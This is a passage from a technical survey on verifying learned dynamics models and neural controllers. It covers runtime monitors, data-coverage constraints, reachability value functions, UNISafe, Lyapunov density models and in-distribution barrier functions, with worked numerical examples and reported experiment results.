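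The proof is too hard if the neurons can take any value, and bounds calculated from all possible images are still too loose because they include images no camera would record. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron in the layer. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes they always will. During operation, a monitor computes these neurons' values for each new image and warns if any is out of range. The proof applies only to images that trigger no warning.

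These ranges form a box, which was often too large for a useful proof. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the smallest and largest differences between adjacent neurons, which shrinks the box to a polyhedron. For example, if two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the extra limits remove 81% of the square formed by their ranges.

With training images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the property about steering far left, conditional on the monitor. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and suspected a flaw in the network itself. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information that does not affect the steering. If a fraction γ of all images show a right bend that the classifier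 misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

The proof concerns single images, without a plant model or closed loop. For a learned dynamics model, an engineer could replace the polyhedron with D, assume in the proof that every pair lies in D, and have a monitor check that each measured pair does during operation. The monitor could also check ε by comparing each measured next state with the model's prediction. A difference above ε at a covered pair would show that the error bound is wrong, which checking coverage alone cannot reveal.

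### Later monitors and generated assumptions

False alarms were an early problem. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested monitors on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting set them off. Even the best one raised a false alarm on 0.62% of images, which at ten images a second would be one every 16 seconds. Cheng replaced each training image's neuron values with bounds that cover all perturbations up to a chosen size, so no image that close to a training image can trigger an alarm. This reduced the rate to 0.125%, and the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions about as often as before. However, any proof must then hold over the wider ranges.

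The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes two further changes. One sorts the training data into clusters and gives each cluster its own box, so a proof can treat the boxes one at a time. The other raises an alarm only when more than a few neurons are out of range. This reduces false alarms, but a proof that assumes every neuron is in range no longer covers every input the monitor accepts. For the proof to apply, the monitor has to reject everything outside the region the proof assumes.

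Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, verify a classifier on a region defined by on-off patterns of neurons, which they mine from data. The patterns cover 84% of the images in MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. If an engineer used the same patterns as a monitored assumption, about one ordinary digit in six would presumably trigger an alarm.

Some assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise, cannot be observed directly. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitor predicted safety failures better than the individual ones. This works only if breaking an assumption usually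 leads to failure. Leaving D may not usually lead to failure, since a model can be right by luck where it has no data.

The approaches so far take the assumption from data and then try to prove safety. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead derive the assumption from the safety property. In their example, a network uses camera images to estimate an aeroplane's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. The aeroplane must stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees of the line. They divide both quantities into intervals and analyse the controller and aeroplane without the network, allowing its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Their algorithm works back from the unsafe states and removes every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the *weakest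 assumption*, which excludes no more than safety requires.

The assumption is small enough to run as a monitor. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aeroplane had 92,709 states, but the assumption had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. The system is safe in the model because the monitor stops it when the estimates violate the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates measured on 11,108 images and found that the probability of a stop tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

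The limit of 0.037 on ε in the running example comes from similar backward reasoning. It is the weakest condition of that form that allows a four-step proof, and the engineer can compute it before collecting more data.

### Alarms after the last moment for recovery

Suppose the engineer monitors coverage in the running example and the plant starts at 0.5. The alarm sounds at step 4, when the state is 1.037. The conditional proof still guarantees that this state is at most 1.2, and therefore safe, because the last prediction started from a covered state. The proof gives no information about step 5, and without intervention the plant becomes unsafe at step 6.

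Adding a fallback that can lower the next state by up to 0.25 at each step only delays the failure from step 6 to step 9. With the fallback, the plant follows x(t+1) = 3x(t) − 2.05 above 1, so the state comes back only if it is below 1.025. From 1.037 it climbs through 1.06, 1.13, 1.34 and 1.98 to 3.89. The engineer couldn't have calculated the limit of 1.025 from the recordings, because it depends on how the plant behaves above 1.

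*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes this mistake in general terms. Every state in which the monitor does not trigger must lie in the *recoverable set*, from which the fallback can return the system to normal without leaving the safe set. A monitor that triggers only once the state is outside the recoverable set is "late by construction", even if the state is still safe.

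Detection also takes time. In the 2023 tutorial's example, a car whose perception system processes ten images a second keeps moving until the monitor notices an error. Monitors that accumulate statistical evidence can be slower still. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned function that should not increase on average while the system runs. At each step, they multiply a running product by a factor that is above 1 when the function rises, and they raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. This limits the probability of a false alarm to α per run. With α = 0.05 and a factor of 1.1 at every step, the alarm takes 32 steps. They describe an alarm as evidence that the safety certificate has lost its support, not as a prediction that the system will become unsafe.

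One alternative is to monitor recoverability directly. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a walking robot can still avoid a fall, and switches to a balancing controller when the prediction is unfavorable or too uncertain. Under the strongest pushes, confident predictions of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. Some warnings came later than that, and the predictions are themselves learned.

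For a stronger guarantee, the monitor has to act before the plant leaves D. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the standard rule, which allows an action only if the system will still be safe afterward and the fallback will still work. In the running example, the monitor would switch to the fallback whenever the model predicts a next state above 1, which happens at any state above 0.833. It would therefore switch at step 3, when the state is 0.864, and the next state would be 0.787 instead of 1.037. From any state between 0 and 1, the fallback leads to at most 0.95, so an error of up to 0.05 would not take the plant out of D.

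This calculation assumes that the model is also accurate when the fallback is in control. Fallbacks tend to use unusual controls, such as full braking, which may be missing from recordings of normal operation. The engineer therefore has to record the fallback in use, or derive its effect from mechanics.

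## Counting departure from the covered region as a safety violation

Verification tools already accept a set of states to avoid. An engineer can therefore make coverage a proof obligation without changing the tool, by adding everything outside D to that set. If A is the original unsafe set and π the controller, the enlarged avoid set is

A′ = A ∪ {x : (x, π(x)) is not in D}.

The reach-avoid problem otherwise stays the same. Every trajectory must reach the goal set without entering A′ on the way. A trajectory that leaves D therefore counts as a failure.

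In the running example, A′ contains every state above 1 or below −1, so the proof covers three steps. As before, the engineer can extend the proof to four steps by checking the last state against A alone, because the model makes no prediction from that state. For the same reason, part of the goal set can lie outside D if nothing remains to be proved after a trajectory reaches the goal. The reachable sets must still include the model error at every step.

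If a planner or filter is still choosing the controls, there is no fixed π, so the avoid set must consist of state-control pairs.

### Dividing the domain into cells

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian solve a problem of this form in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. A trajectory has to reach a goal set, avoid the unsafe regions and stay inside a domain X until it arrives. They compress the state to two dimensions and divide the compressed domain into cells. They represent everything outside the domain as one extra unsafe cell with no transitions out.

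They draw a transition from one cell to another if any state in the first could move to any state in the second, allowing for the error bound of their Gaussian process model. Standard software for finite graphs then labels each cell "yes" if every path from it satisfies the requirement, "no" if none does, and "?" otherwise.

For example, let the model be x(t+1) = 2x(t), let D run from 0 to 1, and let the goal run from 0.5 to 0.75. Each cell includes its lower end but not its upper end.

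| Starting cell | Next states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 | ? |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | ? |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.5 to 0.75 (the goal) | yes |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1, then outside D | no |

Halving the cell from 0.125 to 0.25 gives a "yes" for the lower half and a "no" for the upper half. Model error can instead make a definite answer uncertain. If each prediction can be wrong by up to 0.05, the states from 0.25 to 0.375 can move to anywhere between 0.45 and 0.8, so their "yes" becomes a "?".

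In a test with six state variables and one obstacle, 47% of the compressed domain received a "yes" on average. For a simulated robot with 26 variables, 24 of them distance readings, 48% did. Only a "yes" comes with a guarantee. In the six-variable test, about 40% of trajectories from "no" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. The method deliberately overestimates the obstacle's size in the compressed space.

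Reed and colleagues choose X in advance rather than deriving it from the density of the data. Replacing X with D would give the enlarged problem.

### Tubes that must fit inside the data

Chou and colleagues impose the restriction while planning. Their controller steers the plant back towards a planned path, and they calculate a *tracking tube*, the region around the path that the plant can't leave despite the model's errors. Let s(t) be the tube's radius at time t, c(t) the largest correction the controller may add to the planned control, and r the radius of the balls that make up D. The planner requires each planned pair to lie within

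r − s(t) − c(t)

of some recording. Every pair that the plant could actually visit then lies inside that recording's ball. The c(t) term supplies the allowance for corrections that seemed to be missing from the proof by Knuth and colleagues.

The planner builds a tree of path segments by trying random controls and discards any segment whose tube leaves D or touches an obstacle. The tube widens where the model may be less accurate, which pushes the planner towards regions with plenty of recorded data.

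Chou and colleagues compared this planner with four others on the car, the quadrotor and the deformable object, a simulated rope. The table shows how many runs left their calculated tube.

| Error bound and region | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound, inside D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside D | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside D | 0 (no plan for 19) | no plan for any | 6 |
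| Largest training error, D ignored | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local bound, D ignored | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The first and last rows use the same error bound and differ only in whether the planner has to stay in D, so comparing them isolates the effect of coverage, which the experiments by Knuth and colleagues could not do. Staying in D was not enough by itself, since all ten rope runs left their tubes when the bound was the average training error.

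### Computing backwards from the edge of the data

A tube shows whether one plan stays in D. To intervene in time, a monitor needs to know from which states the controller can still avoid leaving. Control engineers answer this with a *value function*. They start with a margin ℓ(x) that is negative inside the avoid set and positive outside it, and solve

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))},

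where a is the control and f(x, a) the next state. If V(x) is negative, every choice of controls eventually leads into the avoid set.

Suppose the running example has a fallback that can lower each next state by up to 0.1, so the model is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − a with a between 0 and 0.1. Take ℓ(x) = 1 − x, which is negative above the upper edge of D. The current state must be at most 1, and it must be at most 0.917 for the next state to stay within 1 too. The limit is 0.847 for staying within 1 over the next two steps and 0.789 over the next three. As the number of steps grows, the limit approaches 0.5, where the largest correction cancels the growth.

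In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) apply this equation to robots that observe their surroundings through cameras. They train a *world model*, a learned dynamics model that compresses each image into a list of numbers z and predicts the next z from the current one and the control. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed provides ℓ(z), and they approximate V using reinforcement learning on runs simulated in the world model.

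The resulting *latent safety filter* checks each control that a person or policy proposes. If V at the predicted next state is too low, the filter uses the control with the highest value instead. In a simulated task among cluttered objects, it reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered policy. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed value function would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier.

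### UNISafe and the car that teleports

Seo and colleagues show how such a filter can fail. A simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but no training run enters the rectangle. When the world model simulates a car driving into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe position. A value function computed from these predictions therefore treats driving into the rectangle as harmless.

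Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not help, because the car lands somewhere ordinary. UNISafe therefore scores the transition, meaning the current z together with the control. It replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks about the transition that led to z. The symbols κ and ε are the paper's own. Here ε is the highest acceptable disagreement, not the model error bound, and κ is a positive scale factor. With ε = 1 and κ = 0.5, for example, a state with ℓ(z) = 0.8 that the model reaches with u = 1.4 gets a margin of −0.2. The backward computation then gives a negative value to every state from which such a transition, or a known failure, is unavoidable.

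Each of the five or ten networks in the ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next z. Averaging these distributions gives a mixture, and u is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its members. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, so noise in the plant does not raise it. If K equally wide distributions barely overlap, u is close to ln K, or about 1.6 for five networks.

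Seo and colleagues set ε to a high quantile of the per-run quantiles described earlier. For the car, they use 500 calibration runs and 95% quantiles, which makes ε the 476th smallest of the 500 values. Using the highest u in each run, instead of a quantile, made ε too lenient in practice because the disagreement is noisy. Like other conformal thresholds, ε limits false alarms but not missed departures.

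In one test, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 runs in which the car never entered the failure region, then compared the learned value function with an exact solution. The function misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe, but 56% when they raised ε by 0.3. When they replaced u with a density score for z alone, it misclassified 44%. Scoring z and the control together reduced this to 12%.

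They also trained on 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones, some of which hit a circular obstacle. The ordinary latent filter wrongly accepted 30% of unsafe states, while UNISafe accepted 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, the ordinary filter kept the car safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe. This advantage came from the gaps in the data, since both filters classified states equally well with 500 or more random runs.

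In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Controls overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
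| UNISafe with simple ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had the highest success rate, but the version that used simple ensemble variance failed slightly less often, partly because it left many tasks unfinished.

The last test used a real robot arm playing Jenga. The training data contained 720 runs, of which 90 ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of controls that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter but in 8% with UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the controls. They stress that UNISafe does not guarantee zero failures, because the value function and the world model are learned approximations.

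### Wrong predictions without disagreement

UNISafe can help only where the networks disagree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested it on a car crossing a slippery area, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in any training run. The positions, headings and controls there can all appear in the training data, but the car's dynamics are different. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the slippery area than outside it, and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. This is the earlier problem of a covered state with a wrong prediction, so a better map of the training data would not have prevented the crash.

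Their own filter responds to prediction errors instead of trying to avoid unfamiliar states. At each step, it compares the z that the world model predicted with the z inferred from the new image. It uses the recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and takes the lowest value of V in that ball. The radius tends to grow after an error exceeds it and shrink after an error falls within it, but it cannot exceed a limit set from calibration runs. When the car entered the slippery area, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

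Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they altered the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate. On a real arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out. With delayed images, however, the best older filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs.

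The guarantee on the radius is weak for short runs. With the simulation's settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of a run's T steps. For a 100-step run, the bound is 47% of steps. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts intervening.

A larger drawback is that the method can react only after observing an error. In the running example, the first error appears at step 5, when the earlier fallback can no longer bring the plant back. Treating every state above 1 as a violation gives a warning before the plant reaches one. The two methods detect different failures, and an engineer could combine them by using D to prevent departures and observed errors to check the model inside D.

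### Penalties and halting states

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, so it also has to deal with a model that is unreliable away from its data. Many methods penalize unfamiliar transitions in the reward instead of forbidding them. Seo and colleagues tested one such method, LOMPO, subtracting 0.5u from the reward at each step. An unfamiliar shortcut with u = 2 then reduces the reward by one point, so a policy that gains three points from the shortcut should still take it.

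MOReL, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2020, is stricter. If its models' predictions for a transition differ too much, the simulated run moves to a *halting state* with a low reward and stays there. The cell outside the domain in Reed and colleagues' graph works similarly. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a run that earns 10 points and then halts with a penalty of 5 scores higher than one that stays within the data and earns 4. Under the enlarged avoid set, the run that halts fails whatever it earned earlier. A larger penalty would reverse this particular choice, but when transitions are random, a policy with a small enough chance of halting can still have the higher expected total.

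On the block task, the LOMPO policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced these figures to 26% and 36%, although 33% and 23% of runs then remained unfinished. The filter also has its own classifier for known failures, so these results don't cleanly compare a penalty with a hard limit. Seo and colleagues also tried training the filter with CQL and COMBO, which lower the estimated value of unfamiliar controls, but the failure rates were 33% and 41%, no better than with the ordinary latent filter. Lowering the values also distorts the zero level meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones, so the researchers had to set a new threshold using calibration data.

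### Unfamiliar but harmless states

A trajectory can leave D without causing harm, so a filter that treats every departure as a failure can block useful behaviour, as the stalled arm shows.

Seo and colleagues met this problem in their car test. A car that avoids the obstacle may drive out of the area that the training data cover, which is harmless. To avoid penalising this, they tracked the car's true position during training and switched off the penalty outside that area. This works in a simulator, where the experimenters know which unfamiliar states are harmless, but an engineer who has only recordings of a real robot usually doesn't know this.

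For a proof, it is better to change what the verifier reports. If a trajectory enters A′ only by leaving D, the recordings are evidence of neither safety nor danger, so the verdict should be "unknown". The verifier should report "unsafe" only if the plant itself must reach A from some start. The method of Reed and colleagues already has a "?" verdict, but it gives a "no" both to a cell whose paths all leave the domain and to one whose paths all hit an obstacle. Giving the graph two cells without exits, one for known hazards and one for everything outside D, would separate these cases.

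Suppose the unsafe states in the running example start at 0.9 instead of 2. Starting from 0.5, the model predicts 1.037 at step 4, and all four predictions start inside D. If each prediction can be wrong by at most 0.02, the errors add up to at most 0.107 by step 4, so the plant must be at 0.929 or higher. The verdict is therefore "unsafe", and the engineer has to change the controller. With an error bound of 0.03, the plant could be as low as 0.876 at step 4, so this argument no longer proves a violation and the verdict is "unknown".

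The remedy for an "unknown" result depends on its cause. If the cells are too coarse, splitting them may settle the question, as it did in the doubling example. If the error bound is too loose, the engineer needs a better model or a tighter bound. If the trajectory has left D, only new recordings or knowledge from another source will help.

Such knowledge can be modest. In the original example, where states from 2 upwards are unsafe, the engineer might know only that the plant's next state never changes by more than 3 per unit change in its current state. The model is exact at x = 1, where the next state is 1.2, so from 1.037 the next state is at most 1.2 + 3 × 0.037, or about 1.31. This extends the proof from four steps to five. At step 6 the bound is 2.13, which is in the unsafe range, so the verdict becomes "unknown".

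A robot in operation has to do something next, so it can't just report "unknown". Under UNISafe, if even the fallback control produces disagreement above ε, the robot stops and asks for human help. In the Jenga tests, the robot carried on when the target block was a different colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Stopping is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, but a drone has no equivalent way to stop unless the recordings cover hovering or landing from its current state.

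### When every safe route is unsampled

Suppose a robot's recordings cover two rooms but not the doorway between them. Under the enlarged avoid set, no controller can take the robot from one room to the other, even if the doorway is safe. Chou and colleagues encounter this problem when the balls around their recordings form separate pieces. They first look for a radius r that connects all the pieces, but a larger r can increase the model error and make the tubes too wide. If their controller fails its checks at that radius, they reduce r, plan only within each piece and recommend collecting more data.

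The choice is harder if the robot is already in danger. A car may be heading for an obstacle that it can avoid only by swerving more sharply than in any recording. The collision and the swerve both count as violations, and UNISafe ranks them by their margins. If the collision has a margin of −1 and the swerve has κ(ε − u) = −0.2, the swerve has the higher value. If κ is ten times as large, the swerve's margin is −2 and the collision has the higher value. As long as some covered escape exists, κ does not affect which states have a negative value, so tests on ordinary driving could easily miss a bad choice of κ. UNISafe's halting rule would override the swerve, but the car may not be able to stop in time.

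An engineer can avoid depending on κ by ranking the outcomes explicitly. The controller would stay in D if it could, accept an unfamiliar transition if every covered option led to a known hazard, and enter the hazard only if it had no other option. This ranking doesn't prove that the swerve will work. For the doorway, the engineer has time to record a few supervised crossings at low speed and add them to D.

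## Staying inside the covered region for all time

A proof that covers N steps gives no guarantee for step N + 1, and many controllers have to run indefinitely. Checking at every step during operation that the next state-control pair lies in D can fail, because a pair in D can lead to a state where every control gives a pair outside D.

Suppose the running model has a control u between −0.1 and 0.1, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and D contains all these controls at every state from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.8, even the strongest correction, u = −0.1 at every step, moves the state to 0.86, then 0.932, then 1.018. The first two moves pass the check, but at 0.932 no available control keeps the next state in D.

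In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) calls such states "irrecoverable." Kang's example is a drone that flies straight because no obstacle is within the next time step, then gets too close to a tree to turn away in time.

### Invariance over pairs

A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some choice of controls keeps the system in the set forever. In the example, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is control-invariant because the strongest correction cancels the growth at 0.5, the limit found earlier.

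This definition concerns only states, so a robot could satisfy it by staying among familiar states while using controls that appear in no recording. Kang and colleagues therefore extend it to pairs of states and controls. A set of pairs is invariant if, after any pair in the set, some choice of later controls keeps every later pair in the set. In the example, the pair (0.5, −0.1) belongs to such a set because the next state is again 0.5. The pair (0.5, 0) lies in D but does not belong to such a set, because it leads to 0.6.

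Once an engineer has an invariant set of pairs inside D, checking one step at a time is enough. The controller only has to choose a pair from that set at each step, and one will always exist.

### Lyapunov density models

Control engineers use *Lyapunov functions* to prove stability. Such a function gives each state a number, a little like an energy, that need not rise as the plant moves. Kang and colleagues combine this idea with data density. Their *Lyapunov density model* is a continuous function G of state and control that satisfies two conditions. If P is the density of the data and x' is the state that follows the pair (x, u), then

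for every pair (x, u), some next control u' gives G(x', u') ≤ G(x, u), and

G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u) for every pair (x, u).

The first condition lets the controller always keep G from rising. The second means that an upper bound on G gives a lower bound on density. If G is at most −log c at the first pair, the controller can keep it at or below that value forever, and every pair on the resulting trajectory has density at least c. The pairs with G ≤ −log c therefore form an invariant set inside the density level set for c.

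Many functions satisfy both conditions, and some are far too strict. The least restrictive one is

G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(x_t, u_t).

The maximum is the value at the pair on a trajectory with the lowest data density, and minimizing it over the later controls makes that lowest density as high as possible. If this function is continuous, its level sets are the largest invariant sets that fit inside the density level sets.

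To compute it, let E(x, u) = −log P(x, u), start with G = E, and repeatedly replace G(x, u) with

max{E(x, u), min over u' of G(x', u')}.

This update, called a *backup*, is the earlier value function equation with the signs reversed. The value function needs a fixed avoid set, but the same G works for every density threshold.

### The backup on five states

Suppose a plant has five states and the recordings contain seven kinds of move. The table gives each move's share of the data, E (with base-2 logarithms), and G after each round of the backup.

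| Move | Share of data | E | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 to 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 1/16 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 to 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 to 3 | 1/32 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In round 1, the value of the move from state 4 to state 5 rises from 4 to 5, because both moves out of state 5 have the value 5. The value of the move from state 2 to state 4 rises to 4, the value that the only move out of state 4 had before the round. Each round passes the worse, higher values back by one more move. The move from state 1 to state 2 reaches its final value in round 3, and a fourth round changes nothing.

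Suppose the engineer requires every move to make up at least 1/8 of the data, so the limit is 3. A density check at state 1 accepts both moves and gives the move to 2 the higher density. Two moves later, the plant is in state 4 and has to make a move that makes up less than 1/8 of the data. If the limit is applied to G instead, only the moves from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 3 remain, and the plant can stay in state 3 for ever.

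A check that looked three moves ahead would also have rejected the move to 2, but it would miss a longer dead end. Kang and colleagues construct such a dead end for any planning horizon H. A player starts at 0 on the number line, adds the chosen control to the current position, and earns a reward equal to that control. The recordings contain steps to the right from 0 to H, steps to the left from 0 to −H, and staying put at −H. All these pairs of position and control are equally common. At H, the recordings contain many different controls, each rare.

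Within H steps, a planner finds that every pair on the right is familiar, and the rewards are there, so it goes right. Once it reaches 1, the only familiar control is another step to the right, until it reaches H. With H = 10 and 1,000 different controls recorded at state 10, each pair on the way has probability 1/22, and each pair at state 10 has probability 1/22,000. The density check therefore fails even though the planner has the exact dynamics and data distribution. With a limit on G, the planner goes left instead and can stay at −10 indefinitely.

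### Random and stabilising recordings

How much of D remains depends on how the engineer made the recordings. For the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), two data sets can both have states from −1 to 1 and cover equal areas, but use different controls. In the first, the controls are random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. In the second, they are −0.4x plus random numbers in the same range.

With the first data set, a pair belongs to the largest invariant set only if the next state is between −0.5 and 0.5, which is true of 42% of the covered pairs. With the second, the next state is 0.8x plus at most 0.1, so it is never beyond 0.9 and every covered pair belongs to the invariant set. If the engineer keeps only the densest data, shrinking both bands to a half-width of 0.02, the share of covered pairs in the invariant set falls to 8% for the random data and stays at 100% for the stabilising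 data.

Data recorded under a stabilising controller already include controls that keep the plant within the covered region. With random controls, the most common ones are often too weak to hold an unstable plant in place. Kang and colleagues find the same contrast in a two-dimensional plant that spirals outwards when left alone. The invariant set at a high density threshold is very small when the data come from random controls centred on zero, but it contains most of the dense region when they come from a noisy stabilising controller. They computed G on a grid of about four million cells in roughly a minute on a laptop.

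However, data collected under a stabilising controller without added noise have the weakness described earlier when used to learn the dynamics, so the model may be wrong just outside a large invariant set.

### Learning the function from recordings

A grid is impractical for a plant with a dozen variables, so Kang and colleagues train networks. A normalizing flow estimates E, a second network represents G, and a third is trained to output the control with the lowest G. They apply the backup to recorded transitions, which already include the next state, so training needs no dynamics model. An extra term raises G at controls missing from the data, where the network might otherwise underestimate it.

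They then use G to constrain a planner with a learned dynamics model in three simulations.

| Task | State variables | Controls | Recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper moving to a target | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million |
| Lunar lander touching down on a chosen pad | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million |
| Insulin dosing to hold blood glucose at 140 | 2 | 1 | 1 million |

At each step, the planner samples 1,024 controls (8,000 for the lander) and takes the one with the best predicted reward among those that satisfy the constraint. The baselines are a limit on density, a limit on the variance of five dynamics models, and no constraint. The planner rarely succeeded without a constraint. The density and variance limits helped, but the limit on G gave the best performance on all three tasks. The hopper fell over when the limit was loose, stood still when it was very strict, and reached the target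 when it was in between.

This is good evidence against the one-step check, but the planner looked only one step ahead in all three tasks, so the experiments don't show how much a longer look-ahead would have helped the density baseline. When training G for the hopper and lander, Kang and colleagues also assigned low density by hand to recorded points where a run had ended early. The density baseline doesn't seem to have had this advantage.

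The guarantee may not hold when G is learned, because the training can include a discount γ. The discount multiplies the value of the next pair at every backup, which reduces the weight of distant pairs. In the five-state example, the move from state 1 to state 2 has a G of 5 without a discount, but only 2.56 with γ = 0.8. This is below the limit of 3, so the dead end becomes acceptable again. With γ = 0.9, G is 3.65 and the limit still excludes the dead end.

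Kang and colleagues bound the damage from both discounting and fitting errors. Suppose the density model is exact, training has converged, and the learned G is at most −log c at the first pair. Then later controls exist for which

log P(x_t, u_t) ≥ γ^(−t)·[log c − Rδ/(c(1 − γ))].

Here δ is the average error in fitting the backup, and R is the largest factor by which density can rise along any trajectory. With γ = 0.99, c = 0.01 and no fitting error, the guaranteed density falls from 1 in 100 at the start to about 1 in 290,000 after 100 steps. With R = 10, a fitting error of only 0.001 subtracts a further 100 from the logarithm of the guaranteed density at the first step, which leaves no useful guarantee.

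The bound also assumes a finite set of possible state-control pairs. For continuous states and controls, the theory limits only the volume of the region where G is badly wrong, and a reachable set may pass through that region. The theory also guarantees only that suitable controls exist, not that the trained policy will choose them. Given the true dynamics and density, an exact G can therefore be used to prove that trajectories stay near the data, but a learned G only tends to keep them there. Even with an exact G, the proof shows only that the pairs resemble the training data, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee an accurate model.

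### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

A *control barrier function* B is positive or zero inside a safe set and negative outside it, and at every state some control keeps B from decreasing faster than a given limit. This limit shrinks to zero as B does, so a trajectory that starts in the safe set and respects the limit stays there. Engineers use B to filter controls, replacing each proposed control with the nearest one that respects the limit.

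Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn such a function from camera images of safe runs. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a learned model predicts how the list changes. Training pushes B up at recorded states, pushes it down at artificial "unsafe" ones, and penalises recorded transitions where B falls too fast. They make the artificial states by simulating one step from a recorded state with a control that is improbable there. The "unsafe" labels are rough because an unusual control can lead to an ordinary state.

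They tested the filter on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room with a square obstacle in the middle, and the reference controller heads straight for the goal. The data are 5,000 two-second runs with random controls and no collisions. In the second, a car drives round a corridor with four right-angle turns, and the reference controller just drives forward. The data are 450 five-second runs collected by hand. The table shows the share of time in collision (which for the robot includes leaving the room) and, in brackets, the total squared change the filter made to the controls. For the two baselines, it shows results at the threshold with the fewest collisions.

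| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% (0) | 81.0% (0) |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% (109) | 1.6% (278) |
| Minimum density of the control at the current state | 2.5% (189) | 8.8% (751) |
| Maximum variance of an ensemble | 42.9% (53) | 78.6% (43) |

The barrier function had the fewest collisions and changed the controls much less than the density filter, as one would expect from a method that acts before the plant reaches a dead end. The density filter had the advantage of access to the true state. However, both baselines were handicapped because they applied the reference control unchanged if none of 200 sampled controls passed.

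Castañeda and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee invariance for any set. Training encourages the barrier conditions to hold only at a finite number of points, and they may fail between those points. So this method, too, only tends to keep trajectories inside the covered region, although the tendency was strong in these tests.

### Penalties during controller design

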